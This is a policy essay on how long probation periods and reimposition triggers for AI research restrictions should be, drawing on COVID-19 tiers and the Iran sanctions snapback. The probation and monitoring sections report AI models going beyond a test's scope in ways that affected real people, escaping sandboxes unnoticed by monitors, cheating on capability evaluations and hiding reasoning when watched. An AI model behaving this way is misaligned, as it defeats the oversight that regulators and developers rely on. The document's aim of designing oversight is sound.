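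By then the tiers had nearly stopped being useful. Almost everyone was in purple, the strictest tier, so the state had to create a stricter step. On 3 December it announced a Regional Stay Home Order for any region with less than 15% of its intensive care beds free. The order used a new indicator, applied to regions instead of counties, and lasted until 25 January. Designers of a staged relaxation usually start with the strictest step and plan how to loosen it. California's experience suggests also defining at least one step stricter than the starting point, in case conditions become worse than they were at the start.

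When Newsom announced the closures, he apologised for attending an outdoor birthday party in Napa on 6 November, the type of gathering he had been urging people to avoid (Jefferson Public Radio, 2020).

### Softening the rules, then retiring them

By spring 2021, moving back to a stricter tier was no longer close to automatic. Under the later version of the California Department of Public Health's *Blueprint for a Safer Economy*, after a county had two bad weeks, officials would review the latest ten days of data, including hospital figures, and could let the county stay where it was if they saw "objective signs of stability or improvement". At launch, a bad case rate "and/or" bad test positivity had been enough to move a county back, according to the law firm BCLP, but the later text refers to both.

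Some of the flexibility was justified. In a small county in the yellow tier, as few as one new case a week for two weeks could force a return to a stricter tier, so the department began to consider absolute numbers in counties with fewer than 106,000 people. Counties could also contest their assignments, and the state's archived *COVID-19 Blueprint for a Safer Economy Data Chart* for April and May 2021 marks some in its notes as "held in tier" during the dispute. If AI companies had the same right, any company facing renewed restrictions would have a reason to object so that it could keep working while the regulator considered the objection.

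Some reopenings did not have to be reversed when conditions worsened. Schools could open after their county had spent two weeks in red, but the state did not require them to close again if the county fell back to purple, evidently because it considered closing a school mid-term more serious than keeping one closed.

The state also tied its thresholds to vaccination. In March it announced that the purple threshold would rise from seven cases per 100,000 to ten once two million doses had gone to people in the hardest-hit neighbourhoods. At four million doses, the thresholds for the orange and yellow tiers would also rise. This is a sensible way to loosen a standard, because the state named the condition in advance and the condition was a real improvement in protection. For AI, a comparable rule might let a company use more compute for research once an outside tester had confirmed a specific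 improvement in its security.

The criteria for the last step were less precise. The California Department of Public Health's *Beyond the Blueprint for a Safer Economy* set two for reopening fully on 15 June: enough vaccine for everyone aged 16 or over who wanted it, and hospitalisations that were "stable and low". It defined enough vaccine as being able to get an appointment within two weeks, but it gave no figure for low hospitalisations. Every county reopened on the same day whatever its tier, so the rule of moving one tier at a time did not apply. The state kept the option of revisiting the date, but once it had reopened there were no tiers to return to.

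### England's roadmap

England chose a simpler design. Its plan, summarised in the UK Government's *COVID-19 Response* (2021) on 22 February, had four steps that applied to the whole country at once:

| Step | Earliest date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 March and 29 March | Schools reopen; then small outdoor gatherings, and the "stay at home" rule ends |
| 2 | 12 April | Shops, hairdressers, gyms; pubs and restaurants outdoors |
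| 3 | 17 May | Indoor hospitality, cinemas, hotels |
| 4 | 21 June | Nightclubs; the government hoped to remove all legal limits on social contact |

The steps had to be at least five weeks apart, four for data on the previous step to come in and one to give the public notice. Before each step, ministers would apply four tests, none with a numerical threshold: whether the vaccination programme was going well, whether vaccines were reducing hospitalisations and deaths, whether infections risked a surge that would overwhelm hospitals, and whether new variants had changed the risks.

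The spacing was weakest at the start. Step 2 came five weeks after the first half of Step 1 but only two weeks after the second half, which ended the "stay at home" rule. Since the public was due a week's notice, ministers had to decide on Step 2 by about 5 April, with one week of data on the end of that rule. The UK Government's *Roadmap Reviews* (2021), published on 5 April, nevertheless repeated that the five-week gaps allowed four weeks for data to show the effect of the previous step.

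The roadmap had no tiers to return to and no written trigger for going back. The Conservative MP Robert Goodwill said the government aimed to make this the final lockdown and its progress "irreversible", and the slow pace was meant to make that possible. According to the Conservative Party (2021), the Chief Medical Officer had advised that going faster would mean taking each step before knowing the effect of the last, with a greater risk of having to reimpose restrictions.

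When the Delta variant spread in June 2021, the government postponed Step 4 by four weeks, to 19 July, and kept the relaxations from Steps 1 to 3. England used delay instead of snap-back, which works only while there is a step left to delay. All the steps had been taken by the time Omicron arrived that December, so the government made new decisions to bring back a few measures, such as advice to work from home.

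By June 2021 California and England had both vaccinated much of their populations, so neither reopening shows whether staged relaxation alone would have controlled the virus. California could change a county's restrictions in response to a bad month, but businesses had to live with the possibility of closing again. England was able to give people more certainty because ministers expected the danger from the virus to keep falling. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect the danger from AI research to fall as models improve, so a government that called its relaxation of AI limits irreversible would be taking a much larger risk.

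### What the models of alert systems found

Neither government published an analysis showing that its thresholds were the right ones, but researchers in Texas tried to calculate thresholds for the Austin area. In *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020) simulated the area, with about 2.2 million people, from 2020 to September 2021. Under their policy, the city would lock down if the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions rose above 80 a day (215 from October 2020). It could reopen only when the average was back below that threshold and COVID-19 patients filled less than 60% of the beds available for them.

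In the simulations, this policy took 135 days of lockdown, compared with 555 under a permanent lockdown, and kept hospitals within capacity. If the city had reopened for good in May 2020, demand would have exceeded hospital capacity by 80%. A trigger of 50 admissions a day, which looks cautious, added more than 150 days of lockdown. The policy did little to limit deaths, which came to about 2,900 under the triggers and 81 under permanent lockdown. The simulations also assumed that the city could shield vulnerable people with 95% effectiveness. At 80%, the best triggers required about 350 days of lockdown, and more than twice as many people died.

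The same group then added intermediate stages. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, ran 300 simulations for each of several sets of rules from October 2020, with a minimum stay of 14 days in any stage. Four of them are worth comparing:

| Policy | Median days in the strictest stage | Chance that demand exceeds intensive care capacity |
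|---|---|---|
| Optimised, four stages | 14 | 2.7% |
| Optimised, two stages | 65 | 1.7% |
| Thresholds from France (share of intensive care beds in use) | 39 | 38% |
| Thresholds from Harvard (new cases) | 42 | 0% |

The first two rows are the best evidence here for having several steps. Two intermediate stages cut the time under the harshest restrictions by more than three-quarters, with almost the same protection. This result depends on the milder stages slowing the virus, an effect the researchers estimated from Austin's hospital data. The French rule did badly because it reacted too late, probably due to the lag between infection and admission to intensive care.

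Austin used a version of this system from May 2020. In October its hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care capacity for COVID-19 patients from 331 beds to 200, and the researchers concluded that the city should tighten its triggers. City leaders made the change but delayed announcing it until admissions began to rise, because they feared losing public trust. The city entered the strictest stage on 23 December, and the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked on 12 January at just below 200. By March 2021 Travis County, which contains Austin, had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole.

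Yang and colleagues helped to design the system they were assessing, and Austin differs from the rest of Texas in ways besides its alert stages. But the near miss in January is informative, because the old triggers would have been reached later. The thresholds worked because people kept checking the capacity estimate they were based on. Changing a threshold without announcing it would be riskier to copy, especially where a regulator needs companies to believe the published rule.

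### Whether people comply when restrictions return

Any scheme that reimposes restrictions relies on people obeying them a second time. Duque and colleagues assumed that a repeat lockdown would reduce transmission by 90%, instead of the 95% they estimated for the first one. The evidence on whether this assumption was too optimistic is mixed.

Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021), in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*, combined 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries with mobile-phone location data from 124. They compared behaviour with the first month of restrictions and controlled for how strict the rules were at each point. Five to six months in, people's avoidance of gatherings had dropped by 0.68 points on a five-point scale. In the autumn, when many governments were tightening restrictions again, it recovered slightly, to 0.54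 points below its first-month level. Mask wearing, which is much less of a burden, rose by about a point over the same period. Among 50 countries with survey data on trust, distancing declined less in the half where people were more inclined to trust strangers.

The study is observational, so it cannot show why compliance changed. The small autumn recovery may reflect fear as deaths rose, since most of it disappeared once the researchers accounted for deaths, online searches for COVID and the weather. They also had no systematic data on enforcement.

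Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio (2021), in *Lockdown Fatigue*, studied the effect of lockdowns on deaths, rather than on behaviour, in 152 countries up to the end of 2020. Tightening the rules by one standard deviation on a widely used index of strictness reduced the growth in deaths by as much as 75% relative to projections after 60 days. But once a country had spent about 120 days under strict lockdown, whether continuously or in separate spells, further tightening did little. If that is right, lockdowns work for only a limited number of days in total, and reopening in between does not reset the count.

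That conclusion needs some caution because governments tighten restrictions when deaths are rising, which makes the restrictions look less effective than they are, and the researchers' controls may not fully remove this bias. They also found that the effect of reduced movement on deaths weakened over time, so disobedience cannot be the whole explanation. Better treatment and safer workplaces may have left fewer deaths for lockdowns to prevent.

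Other studies differ on how much weariness mattered. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* linked it to weaker intentions to follow the rules, based on surveys in Denmark and Germany and an experiment on 1,584 people. A Dutch study that followed 20,475 people from December 2020 to March 2022 found that adherence stayed mostly stable, while support for the measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic (*Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*). How long restrictions last may matter more than how strict they are, since a German experiment reviewed in *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* found that longer lockdowns lost acceptance while more extensive ones mostly did not.

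A handful of AI companies with auditors on site will not tire of a rule the way millions of households do. The finding about trust probably applies better to them. Petherick and colleagues suggest that people put up with staying home only if they expect strangers to do the same, and a company told to cut its research a second time will likewise want to know whether its rivals will cut theirs.

### From counties to AI companies

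The biggest difference between the COVID-19 tiers and restrictions on AI research is in the data. Every week California published a spreadsheet with each county's case rates, positivity and number of consecutive qualifying weeks, so any restaurant owner could anticipate a change of tier. The indicators that matter most for AI research, such as how often models evade monitoring or how much of the research they do, are few, and the companies hold them. Relying on companies' own reports would be close to the attestation system that California dropped after its summer surge.

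Companies can also influence their incident counts, because one that searches its models' logs carefully will find more misbehaviour than one that barely looks. A trigger based on the raw number of incidents would therefore favour careless companies, unless the regulator also accounted for how many logs each company had checked. California made a similar adjustment to its counties' case rates, to avoid penalising those that found more cases because they tested more people. By spring 2021, testing at twice the state median could halve a county's official rate, while testing too little could raise it by up to 40%. Under that formula, Los Angeles's rate would have risen by about 17% in the last week of August 2020, when the county tested at little more than half the typical rate. Austin avoided much of this problem by using hospital admissions, which depend less on how much testing is done.

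The small-county problem, where a few cases can swing the rate, is worse for AI. There are only a few frontier companies and serious incidents are rare, so one event could decide whether a quarter counts as good or bad. California let officials use judgement when numbers were small. AI regulators will probably need to do the same, which would make the trigger less automatic.

Staged relaxation of AI restrictions would face similar delays. If a regulator applied California's two-reading rule to compute figures that companies might publish every two weeks, it would need four weeks of data before it could act, plus time to check the figures and give notice. A company that had exceeded its limit would keep doing research in the meantime. Infections fall again after restrictions return, but the company would keep whatever it had learned. California could cut its delay from 24 days to about 14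 because daily data already existed, and officials only had to stop waiting for the second week. An AI regulator could do that only if companies had agreed before the first relaxation to supply daily figures on request.

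## How long a probation period has to be

California could base its 21-day minimum partly on the incubation period of COVID-19, but nobody knows how long a dangerous change in AI research takes to become apparent. A regulator therefore has to base the length of a probation period on how often the events it fears are likely to occur.

### Waiting for rare events

Suppose serious incidents, such as an AI agent disabling the software that monitors it, happen at random at an average rate *r*. Over a period of length *T*, a company will average *rT* incidents. The chance of having none is exp(−*rT*), so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−*rT*).

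If a company has one serious incident every six months on average, the expected number of incidents in a two-month probation period, *rT*, is one third. The chance of at least one incident is then 28%, so the company would finish its probation with a clean record almost three times out of four.

| Length of probation | Chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 28% |
| 3 months | 39% |
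| 6 months | 63% |
| 12 months | 86% |
| 18 months | 95% |

A regulator can also use the formula to put an upper limit on the incident rate after a period with no incidents. If *rT* were 3, the chance of seeing no incidents would be about 5%, so the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 divided by the length of the period. This is the rule of three. It also applies to repeated tests, where no events in *n* trials means, with the same confidence, a rate of at most about 3/*n*. Two months without incidents show only that the rate is probably below 18 a year, which is nine times the rate in the example.

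Tests can produce evidence faster than waiting does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, about 21%, 13 runs would have given a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. But 43 clean runs would only have shown that the rate was below about 7%, and a regulator would need about 3,000 to show that it was below one in a thousand. The tests also have to resemble the work the company will do, which this one did only loosely.

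A regulator could also pool the records of several companies. If three companies each had an incident every six months on average, the regulator would have a 95% chance of seeing one within six months, instead of the eighteen it would need with one company. This assumes that the companies are about equally safe, and a clean pooled record could hide one bad company. The regulator could also count near misses. If these were 20 times as common as serious incidents, it would probably see one at a single company within four weeks, but it would need some reason to think that near misses and serious incidents rise and fall together.

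None of these methods works for a catastrophe that can happen only once. The AI Futures Project wants forward-looking risk assessments for this reason, since evaluating an irreversible failure afterwards is no use. Probation suits harms that a company and the public can recover from.

### False alarms

Longer periods also give more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a regulator takes six readings of an indicator, one every fortnight, and each has an independent 10% chance of looking bad when nothing is wrong. The chance that all six look fine is then 0.9⁶, or 53%. If one bad reading is enough to reimpose the restriction, the regulator will reimpose it wrongly in 47% of periods when nothing is wrong.

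California's rule of two bad readings in a row would lower the chance of a false reimposition to 4.6%. Six readings contain five consecutive pairs, and there is a 1% chance that both readings in a given pair are wrong. The total is slightly below 5% because the pairs overlap.

The difference matters more if real problems are uncommon. If one period in five has a real problem and the readings always catch it, about two-thirds of reimpositions under the one-reading rule would be mistakes, compared with about 16% under the two-reading rule.

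However, waiting for two bad readings in a row delays a true alarm by a fortnight, or by about three weeks on average if each reading catches a real problem only 80% of the time. A problem that first appears in the last reading would go unconfirmed, so the rule should extend the period whenever the final reading is bad.

These figures are for one indicator. With four equally noisy indicators, the one-reading rule would produce a false alarm in 92% of periods and the two-reading rule in 17%. Longer periods also produce more false alarms. Over eighteen months, the length the earlier example needed for a 95% chance of seeing an incident, a single indicator would produce two false readings in a row about 30% of the time.

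The arithmetic also assumes the errors are independent. If a benchmark has a flaw that makes a model look more dangerous than it is, the next fortnight's reading will probably have the same flaw, so a second reading adds almost no information. A regulator would do better to confirm a bad reading with a different test, within days if the company can supply the data. The regulator could also set the release level well below the trigger level, which would make a lighter rung harder to enter than to stay in, as in California's larger counties.

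The two-reading rule makes sense for noisy statistics, but a confirmed serious incident should be enough by itself. If investigators establish that a model broke out of a company's real security controls, there is no reason to wait a fortnight for another breakout.

### Growth during the period

AI systems also change while the regulator observes them. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/110 in *t* days. The table compares this estimate with two that METR (2026) gave in January.

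| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 14 days | Growth in 90 days | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, all models since 2019 | 196 days | 1.05-fold | 1.4-fold | 7-fold |
| January, models since 2023 | 131 days | 1.08-fold | 1.6-fold | 18-fold |
| November | 110 days | 1.09-fold | 1.8-fold | 32-fold |

A two-week probation period is short enough for the models to stay much the same, but far too short to learn about rare incidents. An eighteen-month period would reveal an incident that happens every six months, but by the end the company could be using systems that handle tasks 32 times as long as those the original systems could handle. Most of the evidence would then be about systems the company no longer used.

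The trend probably overstates how fast a restricted company would progress, since the restriction is meant to slow it down. If the rung halved the pace, growth would be about 1.3-fold over 90 days and nearly sixfold over eighteen months. But the trend comes from public models, and companies have stronger ones internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that progress at Anthropic clearly speeds up only when its internal models are included.

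Difficulty does not necessarily rise in proportion to task length, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Almost all of this unevenness was between 2 and 30 minutes. Horizons are now many hours long, so equal multiples of length may be closer to equal steps in difficulty.

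Growth can make a clean record misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate of serious incidents rises in proportion to the time horizon, starting at one every six months. The regulator would then have a 95% chance of seeing one within about eight months, instead of the eighteen it would take at a constant rate. But by then incidents would be more than four times as frequent as at the start, so a first month without incidents would be little evidence about the eighth.

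One solution is for the regulator to allow only a fixed list of models to do AI research during probation, which is the "freeze" version of the model-age rule. The company could train new models but not use them for research, so the evidence would at least concern the same models throughout. If the clock instead restarted whenever a new model joined the work, probation might never end. Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), so a 90-day clock would have restarted before it ran out.

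### What a regulator could measure

**Time horizons** are the most familiar indicator, but a poor one for fortnightly readings. METR's web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that METR may measure a model some time after release or not at all. The readings are also noisy. Cotra, who works at METR, reported in March that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, and at the current pace time horizons would take about thirteen months to grow that much. A regulator could not reliably detect a 9% change over a fortnight with readings that noisy.

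METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. As that happens, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to about five weeks of growth. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help.

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A trigger based on how fast horizons are growing would therefore be safer than one set at a fixed horizon of, say, 40 hours, although growth takes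 longer to measure because it requires results from several models.

Even an accurate horizon might not measure the ability that matters. METR also tested models on work that needs judgement, such as designing new evaluations for its own researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Progress is hardest to measure where success is vague or slow to confirm, and both are true of choosing a research direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Both sets of figures could be right, because benchmark tasks are tidier than office work, but a regulator would have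 to specify which one its threshold refers to.

**The share of research done by AI** is closer to what regulators care about. The best public attempt to measure its effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, and wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and translate it into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone.

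This took METR researchers several months with unusually deep access, so nobody is likely to repeat it every two weeks. Much of the evidence had more than one plausible reading, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. A regulator with legal powers could see the evidence, but it would still be ambiguous. If the trigger had been a twofold speed-up, the regulator couldn't have told from METR's range whether Anthropic had reached it.

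Compute allocation is much easier to check every fortnight, but it mainly shows whether a company is obeying the limit. A company could keep exactly to its 10% limit and still have a model tampering with its successor's training.

Incidents are the most direct evidence of danger, but a count of them is only as reliable as the monitoring that detects them. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

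Monitors often rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. But without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The best earlier model managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. In another test covered in the report, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, against less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, and researchers had switched off its safeguards, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

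Probation has to last longer when monitoring is worse. If serious incidents happen every six months on average, a regulator with perfect monitoring needs 18 months for a 95% chance of seeing one. If monitors miss 45% of incidents, it needs nearly 33 months. Worsening monitoring can also make a company appear safer. If monitors go from missing 15% of incidents to missing 45% while the true number stays the same, the recorded count falls by about a third.

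### When the model suspects a test

Running more tests may not catch the missed incidents, because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when researchers told them a monitor was watching.

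A model that considers whether it is in a test won't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring whether it does, using tools that look at a model's internal workings. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that awareness of being tested was linked to an actual choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a regulator can't correct the test results for it.

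This weakens the rule of three, which assumes that the trials resemble the situation the regulator wants to know about. If a model suspects it is being tested, three thousand clean tests are good evidence of how it behaves when it has that suspicion, but much weaker evidence of how it behaves during ordinary overnight research.

Capability tests can also overstate what a model can do. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, so a model may appear to have a skill when it has only found a way round the task. A regulator could then reimpose a restriction because of a capability the model doesn't have.

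The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside assessors working inside a company check how reliably monitors catch deception and examine a sample of the cases the monitors flag. During probation, assessors could plant examples of bad behaviour among the company's real logs and see how many the monitors find. If the monitors caught 55% of the planted cases and recorded eleven real ones, the true number would be about twenty. This estimate assumes that the planted cases are as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to guarantee.

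*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish a small set of figures on how well outsiders can follow their models' reasoning. These would help a regulator tell a real fall in incidents from a fall in detection, but only if companies supplied them every time. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK institute, the first time it had skipped this step, as Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. A probation period should pause whenever a reading is missing, so that a company cannot complete it by not being tested.

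### Why a quiet rung says little about the next

Even perfect indicators would show only how safe a company is at its current stage. Suppose a company may spend 5% of its compute on capabilities research and has no serious incidents in three months. The rule of three gives an upper limit of one incident a month. If the next stage allows 10%, and incidents rise in proportion to the amount of research, the limit becomes two a month. The regulator can estimate the risk of the next stage this way only by assuming that the extra research will be like the old research.

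A clean record on one rung doesn't reliably predict behavior on the next if the next rung admits a new model. At METR's current pace, a model nine months older than the newest ones has a time horizon less than a fifth as long. If a rung allows only models at least nine months old, three months without incident are evidence about the older model. The newer one might be able to do things that the older one couldn't, such as altering training code in a way that reviewers miss. A strict rung also removes the conditions in which some problems occur. A company with little compute for research will run few large teams of AI agents, so its record is little evidence of how such teams behave.

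A probation period without incidents therefore supports staying at the current level of restriction more strongly than it supports moving to a lighter one. To move to a lighter level, the regulator needs separate evidence, ideally from a small trial in which the new model does real research under close supervision before the rule changes for everyone. A company could run this trial during the probation period, so the trial need not lengthen the process.

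Twelve weeks is a reasonable starting point. It allows six fortnightly readings, which is enough to confirm a bad one, and horizons grow about 1.7-fold in that time if the restriction doesn't slow them. But a type of incident that happens twice a year on average has only a 37% chance of showing up within twelve weeks. Lengthening the period to catch such incidents would do more harm than good, because it would bring more false alarms and leave the evidence outdated. The power to reimpose the restriction after a serious incident should therefore continue after the probation ends.

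## How reimposition is triggered: the Iran sanctions snapback

A power to reimpose restrictions years after relaxing them is useful only if someone can still use it when others object. The United Nations Security Council created the best-known power of this kind with Resolution 2231 in July 2015. Three governments used it in August 2025, seven weeks before it expired, and the old sanctions on Iran returned a month later.

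The resolution endorsed a nuclear deal between Iran and six powers: China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions in stages. Most UN sanctions ended in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken a listed set of steps. An arms embargo ran until October 2020 and limits on missile trade until October 2023.

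### From notice to reimposition

The Iran nuclear deal, annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), sets out a dispute procedure. A government that thinks Iran is breaking the deal first complains to the Joint Commission, a committee of the parties, which has 15 days to settle the matter. Foreign ministers can then take another 15 days. During the same period, a three-member advisory board may give a non-binding opinion, which the commission has up to five days to consider. The procedure takes at most 35 days unless the parties agree to extend it.

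If the complaint is still unsettled, the government may notify the Security Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". It does not have to prove the breach, and the resolution does not define "significant". The Council must then vote within 30 days on a draft resolution to continue the relief. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the Council has not adopted one after 30 days, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight GMT. The government that gave notice can stop the process by telling the Council before the 30 days are up that the issue has been resolved.

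This procedure reverses the effect of the veto. A resolution passes only if at least nine of the Council's 15 members vote for it and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it.

| | Ordinary new sanctions | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| What the Council votes on | Imposing sanctions | Continuing the relief |
| Effect of a Russian or Chinese veto | No sanctions | None that helps Iran, since blocking the draft ends the relief |
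| Effect of an American, British or French veto | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Result if the Council does nothing | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

In Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025), Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, explains why the deal included snapback. Under ordinary rules, one permanent member of the Security Council could have protected Iran from new sanctions however badly it broke the deal. With snapback, France, Britain or the United States could give notice and then veto continued sanctions relief on its own. Germany could also give notice, but it has no veto, so it would have needed a permanent member to veto the relief or at least seven members to decline to vote for it.

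The resolution gives businesses some protection if sanctions return. The sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts signed before they return, provided the work is consistent with both the deal and the earlier resolutions. Read literally, that condition leaves little protection for a project that the old sanctions banned. Governments also agreed not to penalise companies for past dealings that the deal allowed.

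The power to trigger snapback would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, when the whole resolution would lapse and the Council would drop Iran's nuclear programme from its agenda. If snapback happened before then, the expiry would be cancelled and the restored sanctions would have no end date. Iran had stated on record that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its side of the deal, so any government giving notice had to expect to lose the nuclear limits.

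### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, although Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019. In August 2020 the Council rejected an American draft to extend the arms embargo, which was about to expire. On 20 August the Trump administration invoked snapback. In the notice, the American ambassador, Craft (2020), claimed that the United States had the right to do so as one of the "JCPOA participants" named in paragraph 10 of the resolution (JCPOA stands for Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the deal's formal title).

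Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members, including Britain, France and Germany, wrote to object, according to Reuters' *Thirteen of 15-member UN Security Council oppose U.S. push for Iran sanctions*. They argued that a country could not use a procedure in a deal it had left. The legal question was closer than this opposition suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2025) explains that the deal has no withdrawal clause, that no later resolution had removed the United States from the list of participants, and that it is unclear whether "participants" includes a government that has stopped meeting its commitments. But the United States no longer took part in the Joint Commission, and Trump had announced in 2018 that his country was no longer a participant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Rejects Iran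 Arms Embargo Extension*.

The Council has no tribunal of its own to decide who was right, though it could have asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. The decision therefore fell to whoever had to carry out the next step. Indonesia held the Council's rotating presidency, and its ambassador wrote that the American letter had "no legal effect". Niger took over in September and kept the same position, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Defies United States on Sanctions Snapback*. On 19 September Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared the sanctions back in force. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wrote the same day that the uncertainty prevented him from proceeding.

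For five months the United States claimed that the sanctions were back in force, while most of the Security Council disagreed. Trump signed an order penalising states that traded arms with Iran, and a memo published by Just Security (2020) warned that such threats forced countries to choose between trading with Iran and trading with the United States. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

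Snapback was automatic only after a valid notice, and the drafters had not provided for disputes over validity. The 30 days passed without a vote, so the sanctions would have returned if the notice had counted.

### The European notice of 2025

By the summer of 2025 Iran had gone far beyond the limits. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) listed the breaches in a letter to the UN on 8 August (E3, 2025). Iran held more than 40 times the permitted amount of enriched uranium, including over 400 kg enriched to 60%, when the limit was 3.67% and weapons-grade is about 90%. It had also installed thousands of banned centrifuges and ended almost all the extra monitoring it had accepted in 2015. Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites that June, after which Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors.

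The three governments offered to extend the resolution for a limited time if Iran reopened its sites to inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not accept, and the three gave notice on 28 August. In their notification they described themselves as "each acting individually", so there were in effect three notices, and Iran would have had to satisfy all three governments.

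The process took 30 days, so the last useful date for a notice was about 17 September. Giving notice in August also meant that the process would end before Russia took over the Council presidency in October, as Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) pointed out. This mattered because in 2020 the Council's president had stopped the process by refusing to act.

Iran, Russia and China argued that the E3 had forfeited their standing by siding with Washington and keeping national sanctions they had promised to lift. The United States had lost on a similar argument in 2020. The Europeans had kept some sanctions past October 2023, citing Iran's own breaches, but they had a stronger case for standing than the Americans because they had never left the deal. Russia also argued that the E3 had skipped the 35-day dispute procedure. The E3 replied that they had started it in January 2020 and spent the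 following years negotiating. This time the Council's president accepted the notice, and South Korea, which held the presidency, submitted the required draft on 8 September.

The notice had some effect. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume, and Russia said this met the European conditions. But according to Security Council Report's account from late September, the agreement had no deadlines, and nobody could have checked before the 30 days ended that Iran was carrying it out. France told the Council that Iran had still not revealed the location of some 450 kg of enriched uranium, and called disclosing it "a minimal demand".

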